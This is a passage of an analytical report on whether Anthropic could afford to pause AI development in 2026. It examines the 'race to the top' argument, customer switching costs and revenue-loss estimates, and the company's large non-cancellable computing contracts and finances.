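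Anthropic's own statements suggest that k is positive. According to Yeni Şafak, the company acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take them. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this alone proves little. But Amodei had no such reason when he told Patel that Anthropic makes the commercial pressure "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". Caution could still be a net cost even if he is right that it brings some rewards.

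### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei argues more broadly that a successful careful company changes how its rivals behave, which he calls a "race to the top". In the November essay he said this doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose it over other employers for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. He compared the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thought people underestimate it because it is decentralised.

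If this works, it makes up for a weakness in the lead-then-slow plan, which is that a leader's caution protects the world only while the leader is ahead. A practice that rivals have copied keeps protecting people after those rivals overtake the leader.

The practice of letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies has recently spread in this way. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitments excellent, but said in his reply to the November essay that neither company was providing the full access it had promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

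Mowshowitz also slightly doubted the recruiting story. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, and a rival that hears the praise may overestimate how much recruits care. He thought this overestimate usually does good, but rivals could lose interest once they notice it. Dubach questioned whether the race to the top explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, since all three companies faced similar pressure from regulators and might have written similar documents anyway.

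The most serious criticism is that Anthropic has to build frontier models to set an example with them. Amodei conceded in November that there is "a real tension here", since the race to the top works better from the front but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argued more harshly that Anthropic's conduct induces other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and he considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". He added that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks the example would be less powerful. If they are right, Anthropic has to show that the influence it gains by leading justifies the speed its lead adds to the field, and nobody has measured either.

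Anthropic's answer to the charge that it speeds rivals up applies only to China. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that tighter controls on chips and action against copying could give democracies a "commanding lead" and avoid a neck-and-neck race. These measures would not slow OpenAI or Google, which can buy the same chips. Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's closest rivals are therefore American, and they are the ones most likely to speed up in response to it.

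### The facts in dispute

People on both sides accept that commercial pressure is strong, so much of their disagreement is about k. If a company that slows for a few months keeps its customers, staff and access to capital, k is small and the company can use its lead to pause. If these go to a rival, it will lose more of its lead than it planned, and perhaps all of it. The delays of 2026 provide some evidence, although most were short.

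They also disagree about whether precautions spread faster than capabilities. Dubach proposed this comparison as a test of the race to the top and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster, though he offered no measurement. Rivals have tended to match a leader's score in three or four months, so a precaution that takes a year to spread would reach them after they had caught up several times. The pretraining delay is a small test. If no rival has announced anything comparable by the time Anthropic starts training in January, the case for a race to the top will look weaker.

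It is much harder to find out whether the frontier would have moved more slowly without Anthropic. Amodei's strategy assumes that others would have built the same models at nearly the same time with fewer precautions. His critics think Anthropic's success drew money and effort into the race. Nobody can observe a world without the company, so this may never be settled.

Even if Amodei were right about all of this, managers with the money and votes to pause might still decide against it if it became expensive. Anthropic's founders have both, and so far they have given up some months of Mythos sales and six weeks of pretraining. The first evidence of what a longer delay would cost will probably come from customers, because many can leave within days of a rival's release.

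## Whether customers stay when the leader stops releasing

When a company pauses, its customers can keep using its older models or move to a rival's newer one. To move, a customer's engineers have to rewrite the instructions they tuned to the old model and check the new results, and its lawyers and security staff may have to approve the new supplier. Economists use the term "switching cost" for the money, time and rework a customer loses by moving. Customers are locked in when this cost keeps them with a supplier they would otherwise leave.

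### Bargains first, higher prices later

The economists Paul Klemperer and Joseph Farrell developed much of the theory of switching costs. In a simple version, several companies sell the same service over two periods. Say the service costs $100 a period to provide, and a customer who changes supplier between the periods pays a switching cost of $30.

1. In the second period, no rival can profitably charge less than $100. The customer's current supplier can charge up to $130, because leaving would cost the customer $100 plus the $30.
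2. Each customer won in the first period is therefore worth $30 of profit later, so companies compete for customers by cutting their first-period prices.
3. They can cut as far as $70, where the early loss cancels out the later profit.

A company with many locked-in customers is tempted to raise prices and profit from those customers, while a company with few will discount heavily to win more. In a fast-growing market, winning new customers matters more, so even large companies tend to keep their prices low.

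Lock-in partly protects a leader that pauses. Suppose a business would save $5,000 a month with a rival's better model, but switching would cost it $30,000 in engineers' time. Switching would pay for itself after six months, so if the business expects the leader to catch up in three months, it will stay. A leader that announces a short pause with an end date should therefore lose fewer customers than one that stops indefinitely.

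But the prospect of lock-in also makes pausing more expensive, because customers who choose a rival during the pause will be hard to win back. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If that number grew at a steady percentage rate, nearly half of them passed the $100,000 mark in the last three months. A company that released nothing for a quarter at that stage would be left out when many customers first chose a supplier.

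### How easily customers can leave

Developers who pay by the token can leave most easily. Vercel's AI Gateway, which connects applications to many companies' models, handles more than 100 trillion tokens a month. In its November 2026 report, summarised in Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, Vercel found that more than half of requests for language models went to models less than two months old. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four of the teams using it had moved to another model, and six in ten had switched to a different AI company. Vercel estimated that a model's use halves in about six weeks.

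These customers are probably the most mobile in the market. Easy switching is the gateway's main attraction, as Clubic pointed out, so it draws people who want to switch. Some of them also keep using old models for a long time. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) shows that in mid-November 10.2% of the gateway's teams were using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, while only 9.6% were using Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. But old, cheap models earn little. Haiku 4.5 accounted for 1% of businesses' spending on Anthropic in July, according to figures from the corporate-card company Ramp that Willison (2026) reposted.

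Many heavy users already have several suppliers, so they don't need to find a new one. Vercel (2026) reported that most applications that send a million or more requests through its gateway use at least 11 models. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) includes data on businesses that use model-serving platforms, which give access to hundreds of models, including open ones. Of these businesses, 85.8% also paid OpenAI, 93.2% paid Anthropic and 96.4% paid at least one, so about 83% paid both. They are only 5.8% of the businesses that buy AI, but their median spending in June was $248 per employee, against $10.59 for all businesses that buy AI. A customer like this can move most of its spending to a rival without closing its Anthropic account.

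Coding tools are harder to replace. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had 54% of the business market for AI coding. PitchBook argued that companies had built the tool into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software, and that this would keep them as customers longer than any lead on benchmarks. This is plausible for large companies, but PitchBook gave no figures for how long customers stay. Developers whose editor works with many models can switch models fairly easily, as TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) noted. The lock-in is therefore strongest for customers who use Anthropic's own tool as well as its model, and their number is growing. More than half of Anthropic's $100,000 customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its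 own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

A company-wide contract can legally bind a customer for its full term, but few of Anthropic's customers seem to have signed a binding one. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus warned that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend, trading lower prices for lock-in much as the theory predicts. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales it hadn't yet delivered, which accountants call remaining performance obligations. It had sales of $16.96 billion in the following quarter, so its contracts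 covered less than two months of sales at that pace.

Muppidi and Hirsch reported that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. None provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If an average-sized customer among the five left, Anthropic would immediately lose about 5% of its revenue.

Less is known about consumers, since Ramp counts companies' payments and Vercel counts developers' traffic. Monthly subscribers can cancel at any time, but may stay out of habit or because the service stores their old conversations. Individual subscribers account for at most about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, since businesses' use-based fees make up about 80%.

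Anthropic's filing also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, but this figure doesn't show how much of the original spending was lost. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explained that customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900, even after counting those who left. If a fifth of the original spending had disappeared, the rest would only have to grow a little over elevenfold to produce the same figure. The figure also comes from a year in which Anthropic released new models every few weeks.

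### Prices and market shares in 2026

Axios reported in June, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), that an AI consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

Ramp found that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March (Fortune, 2026). The average price they paid fell partly because they bought cheaper models and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. Frontier models' share of their use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

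TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reported that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, up from 13% in April, but received only 14% of the spending. On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open model. Anthropic received most of the spending through the summer, and its share barely changed until the autumn.

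| 2026 | Anthropic's share of gateway spending | Average price per token, against the month before |
|---|---|---|
| April | 61% | not given |
| May | 65% | up almost 20% |
| June | 61% | flat |
| July | 65% | down 13.6% |
| August | 64% | down 23.2% |
| October | about 32% | not given |

Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic took 70–80% of spending on high-stakes work such as coding agents and back-office agents. In July, according to Vercel, customers paid on average 4.4 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for other companies'. They could have switched easily, so lock-in doesn't explain the higher price. They were presumably paying for better answers, and would have less reason to pay more if a rival's answers became better.

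The October figure comes from Clubic, which reported that Anthropic's share had halved since December. Anthropic's share was at least 61% in every month from December to August, so almost all of the fall happened in about two months. Its 20% cut to the price of Claude Opus can explain only a small part of the fall. Even a 20% cut to everything it sold, with no increase in use, would have lowered its share only from 64% to about 59%. Spending on image and video models also rose, and other companies' models led those categories. But some of the money must have gone to rivals' text models while Anthropic was still releasing models. Its Opus 5.5 was the gateway's top model by spending in October.

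OpenAI's share rose from about 9% in December to nearly 15% in October. Clubic doesn't credit the July price cut, and the timing only partly fits. Ramp found in *Cracks in the AI thesis* that the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by only 0.23 percentage points that month. A more expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have helped in September. It cost twice as much per token as OpenAI's previous flagship, yet it took 7.7% of all gateway spending in its first 12 days, according to TechCentral.ie. Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier at the same price, took 3.7%. Even if all of OpenAI's gain came from Anthropic, it would account for only about a fifth of what Anthropic lost.

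Ramp's figures and Vercel's cover different periods and different customers, which may explain why they seem to conflict. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose to 43.5% in July, but Anthropic soon lost half its share of spending on Vercel's gateway. Ramp also counts a business that spends $100 the same as one that spends $1 million, so its figures can miss a large shift in spending by customers who keep their accounts open.

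### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the US government blocked it soon afterwards. Customers could buy it again in July, after what TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) called a "temporary suspension". Ramp's newsletter said the model was "so good its release was briefly blocked", but this was not an official reason. For customers, the block was much like Anthropic withholding its best model by choice.

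Few customers seem to have left. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, but Vercel reported that total spending rose by 27% that month, so Anthropic's sales there still grew by about 19%. Those sales were about 6% lower than they would have been at the May share, though the suspension may not explain the whole shortfall, since the share had also been 61% in April. There is also no sign of a rush to OpenAI, as Ramp found that the proportion of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points in June while OpenAI's was flat.

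By July Anthropic's share was back at 65%. Fable 5 alone took 13.2% of the gateway's spending that month, so some customers had returned to it or tried it for the first time. But Fable 5's share fell to 4.9% in August, after Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price per token. Nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back on it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model.

Ramp's customers showed less interest from the start. In its first month back, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on them. Ramp blamed the price, though thezvi also mentioned problems with how Anthropic retained customers' data. Some businesses may have decided during the suspension that they could do without the model, but the figures don't distinguish that from the effect of the price.

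The suspension was a mild test of what happens when a leader stops releasing models. It was short and affected only one model, which had launched too recently for many customers to depend on it. Anthropic continued to sell Opus 4.8, which accounted for 28% of businesses' spending on Anthropic in July, according to Ramp. When customers found Fable 5 too expensive, Anthropic could offer a newer, cheaper model, whereas a company that had stopped releasing models would have had only older ones. The episode suggests that customers will wait a few weeks for a model they expect to get, but it provides little evidence about how they would respond to a six-month pause.

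### Why the 80% figure isn't the rate of loss

Ramp's July breakdown supports Yeni Şafak's report that more than 80% of revenue comes from models less than six months old. The ten Claude models that Willison listed made up 63% of businesses' spending on Anthropic. The three oldest, all from 2025, accounted for 3 of those 63 points, and models released since February accounted for nearly all of the other 60.

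A new model takes most of its sales from the same company's old ones, so the 80% figure doesn't imply that a company that released nothing for six months would lose 80% of its revenue, or about 23% a month. Suppose a company earns $100 a month from an old model, then releases a better one. Customers move $70 of their spending to the new model and spend a further $15 on it. The new model now brings in $85 of the company's $115, or 74%. Without the release, many of those customers would have kept spending the $70 on the old model.

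Fable 5 took 13.2% of the gateway's spending in July, but Anthropic's total share was no higher than in May, before Fable 5 existed. Much of that spending probably came from customers who would otherwise have bought another Claude model.

The share of revenue from models less than six months old also depends on how often a company releases models. Six months after its last release, that share is zero, even if the company hasn't lost any customers. Anthropic's sales are also growing so fast that most of its revenue comes from spending that didn't exist six months earlier. New customers tend to pick new models, which raises the share, but they might still have bought an older model if no new one had been available.

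The 80% figure does show that customers upgrade quickly when they can, but not whether they would switch to a rival's model if their own supplier had nothing new. The best evidence on that comes from the gateway.

### An estimate of the monthly loss

The share of revenue the leader loses each month is the share that customers could easily move to other companies, multiplied by the fraction of that share they move that month. This is relative to what the leader would have earned if every customer had stayed.

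At most about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, the part businesses pay by use, can easily move to a competitor. Some of that is tied up in coding tools and company-wide arrangements. If half of it is, 40% of revenue can move easily, but the half is a guess because nobody outside the company knows the true split.

The Fable 5 suspension gives a low estimate of how fast this revenue moves, since Anthropic's sales on the gateway were about 6% lower that month than they would otherwise have been. The November data give a high estimate. If a model's use halves every six weeks, it falls by about 39% in a month, and if six in ten of the teams that leave go to another company, about 23% of the spending goes with them. This overstates the net loss because teams also arrive from other companies. A leader that paused would probably still attract some of them while its models were competitive, so the middle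 estimate halves the 23% to about 12%, though the halving is also a guess.

| Estimate | Revenue that can move easily | Share of it that moves each month | Loss of total revenue per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 6% | about 2% |
| Middle | 40% | 12% | about 5% |
| High | 80% | 23% | about 18% |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $5.65 billion a month. If underlying demand stayed flat, three months of losses would cost it about $0.7 billion at the low rate, $1.6 billion at the middle rate and $5.4 billion at the high rate. By the third month, its monthly revenue would be 6%, 14% or 45% lower.

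Demand has been growing, so the loss might first appear as slower growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 14% a month in the third quarter. If the company could keep up that pace with its existing models, a 5% loss would reduce growth to about 8% a month, and an 18% loss would turn it into a decline of about 7% a month. These figures are too favorable to the leader, because some of the growth came from new releases.

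The third quarter is a rough check on the estimates, because Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals' then. thezvi described this as a rough patch and thought it helped explain why revenue growth slowed from about 35% a month in the second quarter to 14%. If weaker models caused the entire slowdown, they cost Anthropic about 16% of its revenue per month, which is close to the high estimate. If they caused a third of it, they cost between 5% and 6%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggested that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products might be nearing saturation, and thezvi noted claims that use is seasonally low in the summer. Growth that fast was also bound to slow at some point. For those reasons, the middle estimate seems the most reasonable, but the evidence doesn't rule out the high one.

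A leader wouldn't lose customers at these rates from the first day, because it would still have the best model until a rival passed it, which has tended to take three or four months. A leader that paused for six weeks might lose very little, especially if it delayed only pretraining and kept releasing upgrades. The losses would continue for a while after the pause ended. Customers who had rebuilt their systems around a rival's model would have to rebuild them again to come back, and would expect a discount.

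The leader could cut prices to keep its customers, but a 20% cut to everything it sells, with no increase in use, would immediately reduce its revenue by about as much as four months of losses at the middle rate. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst quoted by Yeni Şafak, said that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if use kept growing as it had. But that forecast covers the whole industry, and a company with nothing new to sell might not get its share of that growth, even with lower prices. The leader would also still have to pay for the computing capacity it reserved when it expected sales to grow.

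## Computing contracts signed against future revenue

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It must therefore forecast its sales a year or more ahead and promise suppliers fixed sums based on that forecast. A deliberate pause would have much the same effect on these contracts as a forecast that was too optimistic.

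### What happens when the forecast is wrong

Amodei's remark to Patel about a "10x revenue curve" shows how much depends on the forecast. Sales that grow tenfold a year will be about 32 times as large in 18 months, while sales that grow threefold a year will be only about five times as large. A company that ordered enough computing for the faster rate but grew at the slower one would have about six times as much as it needed. If the tenfold growth came a year late, sales would be a tenth of what the company expected when the bills arrived. A sensible company would order less than such a forecast implies, but even a cautious order depends on a growth rate that nobody knows.

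Anthropic ordered too little computing capacity for the summer of 2026, so it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts. That was a main cause of the third quarter's operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The shortage cost Anthropic part of a quarter's profit and probably some sales, whereas ordering far too much can bankrupt a company, because it owes the money for years.

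Anthropic owes suppliers $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The $10.8 billion of sales that customers had signed for by the end of June would cover about 15% of that. The rest has to come from customers who can leave at short notice, or from savings. In a passage of its prospectus that Kahn quoted, Anthropic wrote that to meet these commitments it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly." It also expected its growth rate to fall.

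### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing deals range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion, because they count different things and because Anthropic kept signing contracts all year. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, according to a confidential draft of its prospectus. When the public version appeared in October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up every deal named in it and got between $782 billion and $807 billion. A deal-by-deal comparison shows that the two totals are consistent.

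| Partner | September draft ($ billion) | October filing ($ billion) | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Only if there is a default |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | Only for a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
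| SpaceXAI | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| AMD | over 20 | over 20 | Only for a breach, but no fixed sum |
| Nscale | not listed | up to 44.6 | In limited cases; pays only for what arrives |
| Lambda | not listed | 41.3 | Partly |
| Google and others, chips for 2028–2031 | not listed | 125–150 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |
| Total | about 518 | 782–807 | |

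The draft described about 80% of the $518 billion as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $413.7 billion, also about 80%, so they were presumably the fixed part. About half of the increase to $807 billion comes from the chips for 2028–2031, whose cost is an estimate. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned against treating that figure as fixed liabilities, since it mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

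*Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026), a summary of a Fortune report, gives the lowest figure, $417 billion for agreements lasting from one to 20 years. Adding the chips for 2028–2031 brings the total to $542–567 billion. UA.News says Anthropic had signed these agreements by the end of 2025, but that looks like a mistake. Tom's Hardware put Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at that point at only about $55 billion, and the Google and Amazon contracts began in April and May 2026. The figure more likely covers agreements signed since then.

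Anthropic's own published total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, including purchases and leases that run as late as 2045. It leaves out the chips for 2028–2031 and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed price. With them, the total would be about $1.05 trillion.

According to AdValorem's investor newsletter *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), roughly $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came from deals that Anthropic could end or that depended on conditions not yet met. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, that Anthropic has to pay. No other source here gives the figure, but 76% is close to the 80% in the September draft.

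The flexible part of these contracts is mostly computing that Anthropic rents by the month. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok models, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it delivers its full capacity. Anthropic can give notice after the initial periods end, in January and March 2027. If it began a six-month pause in December 2026, it would therefore save little on this contract until the pause was nearly over.

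### What a six-month pause would cost

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs averaged $5.8 billion a month, against revenue of $5.65 billion. Excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations, costs were about $5.2 billion a month. That estimate may be slightly high, because Asianet Newsable reported an adjusted margin of 15%, which implies costs of about $4.8 billion.

Suppose Anthropic pauses, revenue falls by 10% a month for six months, and costs stay the same. Ten percent is between the middle and high estimates of how fast customers would leave. Over the six months, Anthropic would take in $23.8 billion and spend $31.2 billion, a shortfall of $7.4 billion. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the pause would use less than 6% of that.

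A pause would lower some costs, because Anthropic could let some of its expensive short-term computing lapse and would pay less commission to the cloud companies that resell Claude. But the payments under its long contracts are about to rise. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 averages $5.9 billion a month, while Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on all its computing in the third quarter. If the contract payments replaced that spending and were spread evenly over the year, total costs would be about $7.8 billion a month.

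The table shows how much cash Anthropic would gain or lose over six months at each level of costs, for five paths of revenue.

| Revenue each month | Revenue over six months | Costs at $5.2 billion a month | Costs at $7.8 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 14% (no pause) | $55.0 billion | gains $23.8 billion | gains $8.2 billion |
| Grows 8% | $44.8 billion | gains $13.6 billion | loses $2.0 billion |
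| Falls 5% | $28.4 billion | loses $2.8 billion | loses $18.4 billion |
| Falls 10% | $23.8 billion | loses $7.4 billion | loses $23.0 billion |
| Falls 18% | $17.9 billion | loses $13.3 billion | loses $28.9 billion |

The 8% path combines the third quarter's growth with the middle estimate of customer losses. On that path, a pause would cost Anthropic almost no cash, even with the higher contract payments. But the table leaves out the extra cost of serving more customers, so it makes the paths with growth look better than they are.

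None of these losses would threaten Anthropic in six months. The largest is $28.9 billion, and Anthropic's November share sale brought in about $79.4 billion, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The proceeds and the September balance add up to about $211 billion. Anthropic had also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to business partners, including several of its suppliers.

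Most of the cost of a pause is money the company never earns. If revenue fell by 10% a month instead of growing by 14%, Anthropic would take in $31 billion less over a six-month pause. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving customers, partners' fees and marketing, so the lost revenue would mean about $21 billion less after those expenses. At the end of the pause, its revenue would be $3.0 billion a month instead of $12.4 billion. Even if growth of 14% a month resumed at once, it would need 11 months to reach $12.4 billion. The company probably wouldn't have sustained that growth, but a six-month pause could still set its sales back by more than a year.

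A company with the same revenue and costs but only $10 billion in savings would survive the six months if costs stayed flat, but it would have $2.6 billion left and still be spending $2.2 billion a month more than it took in. If its contract payments rose, it would run out of money early in the fourth month. It would have to raise more before then, while its sales were falling, so it couldn't promise a six-month pause.

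### When the larger bills arrive

Anthropic's savings are so large because it raised the money before most of the bills came due. In the first nine months of 2026, it generated $6.57 billion in cash from operations and raised $110.74 billion from financing, according to figures from its accounts quoted in *Anthropic IPO* (Waters, 2026). Waters is a harsh critic of the company, but the numbers are consistent with thezvi's.

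Anthropic's computing bills will be much larger from late 2027. The company expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall due before the end of 2030. If that means about $440 billion, with about $70 billion due in the first year, the remaining $370 billion averages about $114 billion a year over the following 39 months. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals alone will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue run rate in the third quarter was $68 billion. It also spends about $23 billion a year on things other than computing, so by 2028 it will need roughly twice its current revenue to break even.

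If revenue stopped growing and stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would be short about $26 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $69 billion in each year after that, and its $211 billion would last until about the middle of 2030. If it had started the six-month pause in October 2026, with revenue falling 10% a month and then staying at $3.0 billion a month, the money would last until about the spring of 2029. Both cases assume that Anthropic doesn't cancel or cut anything.

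A pause of a few months wouldn't threaten Anthropic's solvency, but a failure to resume growth afterwards would within a few years. Understanding AI noted that at the end of June only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic. It also thought Anthropic's yearly revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. The need for growth limits a short pause more than cash does. The longer the pause, the more the two limits merge, because the company is counting on growth to pay its later bills.

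Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic as an example to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing for frontier models. This supports the view that Anthropic could afford a short pause. But lenders and investors financed Anthropic while its sales were multiplying, and they might not offer the same terms to a company that had chosen to pause.

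After the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He also said the sale had strengthened the company's finances. That is true for the next year or so, but by 2028, taking as long as necessary could cost Anthropic around $100 billion a year unless it first reduces what it owes.

### Suppliers, lenders and rivals

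Some of Anthropic's contracts become more expensive if its revenue disappoints. Under a deal from March 2026, it can pay part of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reported that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can take shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest, and converting at the lower price would give Broadcom about $49 billion worth of shares. Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

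Suppliers and their lenders have also bet on Anthropic's growth. In October three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company's $63 billion purchase of Broadcom chips and networking equipment, which the company will lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. The most Broadcom could have to pay is about $43 billion.

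These arrangements give the suppliers reason to dislike a pause, but also reason not to push a pausing customer into bankruptcy. The Broadcom equipment uses Google's TPUs, which suit fewer users than Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said this makes them riskier to lease again. If a pause left Anthropic short of cash, Broadcom might do better to accept late payment than to take the chips back. It would have less reason to be patient if Anthropic seemed able to pay but unwilling to earn the money.

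Some of these payments go to Anthropic's rivals. In the October filing, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $1.3 billion a month over the life of the contract. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the draft that CNA described. If Anthropic paused and its customers moved to Gemini, Google would collect both their fees and Anthropic's minimum payments, though its investment in Anthropic would slightly offset this gain. SpaceXAI also competes with Anthropic, and either company can end their contract on 90 days' notice.

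Google and Meta can pay for their computing hardware with advertising revenue, and when Google slows work on a model, it can use the chips for its other products or rent them to cloud customers. OpenAI is closer to Anthropic's position because it depends on selling AI. Its Stargate project is a $500 billion plan for data centres, but CNA reported that OpenAI expected to share the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. These partners reduce what OpenAI has to pay upfront, but they presumably still expect to recover their money from its future payments.

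### Why fixed payments can make a company bolder

The economists James Brander and Tracy Lewis showed in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986) that debt can make a company compete more aggressively. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so once a company can't pay its creditors, the size of its losses makes no difference to them. They therefore care more about how a strategy performs in a good market than in a bad one.

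Suppose a company must choose between two plans, and good and bad markets are equally likely. The cautious plan brings in $110 billion in a good market and $90 billion in a bad one, an average of $100 billion. The aggressive plan brings in $140 billion or $50 billion, an average of $95 billion. A company with no debts would choose the cautious plan.

If the company owes $80 billion, the cautious plan leaves the shareholders $30 billion or $10 billion, an average of $20 billion. The aggressive plan leaves them $60 billion or nothing, an average of $30 billion. The shareholders prefer the aggressive plan even though it earns less overall, because the creditors take the loss in the bad market.

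In Brander and Lewis's model, two rivals first choose how much to borrow and then how much to produce. Each expects a heavily indebted rival to produce a lot, and so produces less itself to keep prices from falling too far. Each company therefore has a reason to borrow before producing, and both end up producing more and earning less than if neither had borrowed. The result holds if extra output pays best in good markets and reverses if it pays best in bad ones. AI companies probably meet the first condition, since they run short of chips when demand is strong.

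A non-cancellable computing contract works much like debt. The capacity also costs the same whether or not the company uses it, so training another model looks cheap. If this reasoning holds, a leading company with large contracts will be reluctant to slow down, and rivals who know this will doubt its promises to do so, which matters if a pause requires several companies to agree.

For Anthropic the effect is probably weak at the moment. Shareholders gain from gambling with creditors' money only if there is a real chance the company will fail, and Anthropic's savings are about three times what it owes over the next year. Its founders also have a reason to avoid large gambles, because they would lose control if the company went bankrupt. The effect would grow stronger in 2028 or 2029 if revenue had stalled. It could already be stronger at a rival with similar contracts and less cash.

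### Moving the chips to safety research or renting them out

A company that stops training can't cancel most of its computing contracts, but it can use the machines for other work. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and its own software distributes work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. At least two-thirds of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. At that share and the third quarter's rate of spending, stopping all research and training would have freed about $2.2 billion of computing a month, or about $13 billion over six months. The company could use it to run experiments on its existing models or thousands of copies of Claude on safety problems, as the lead-then-slow plan requires.

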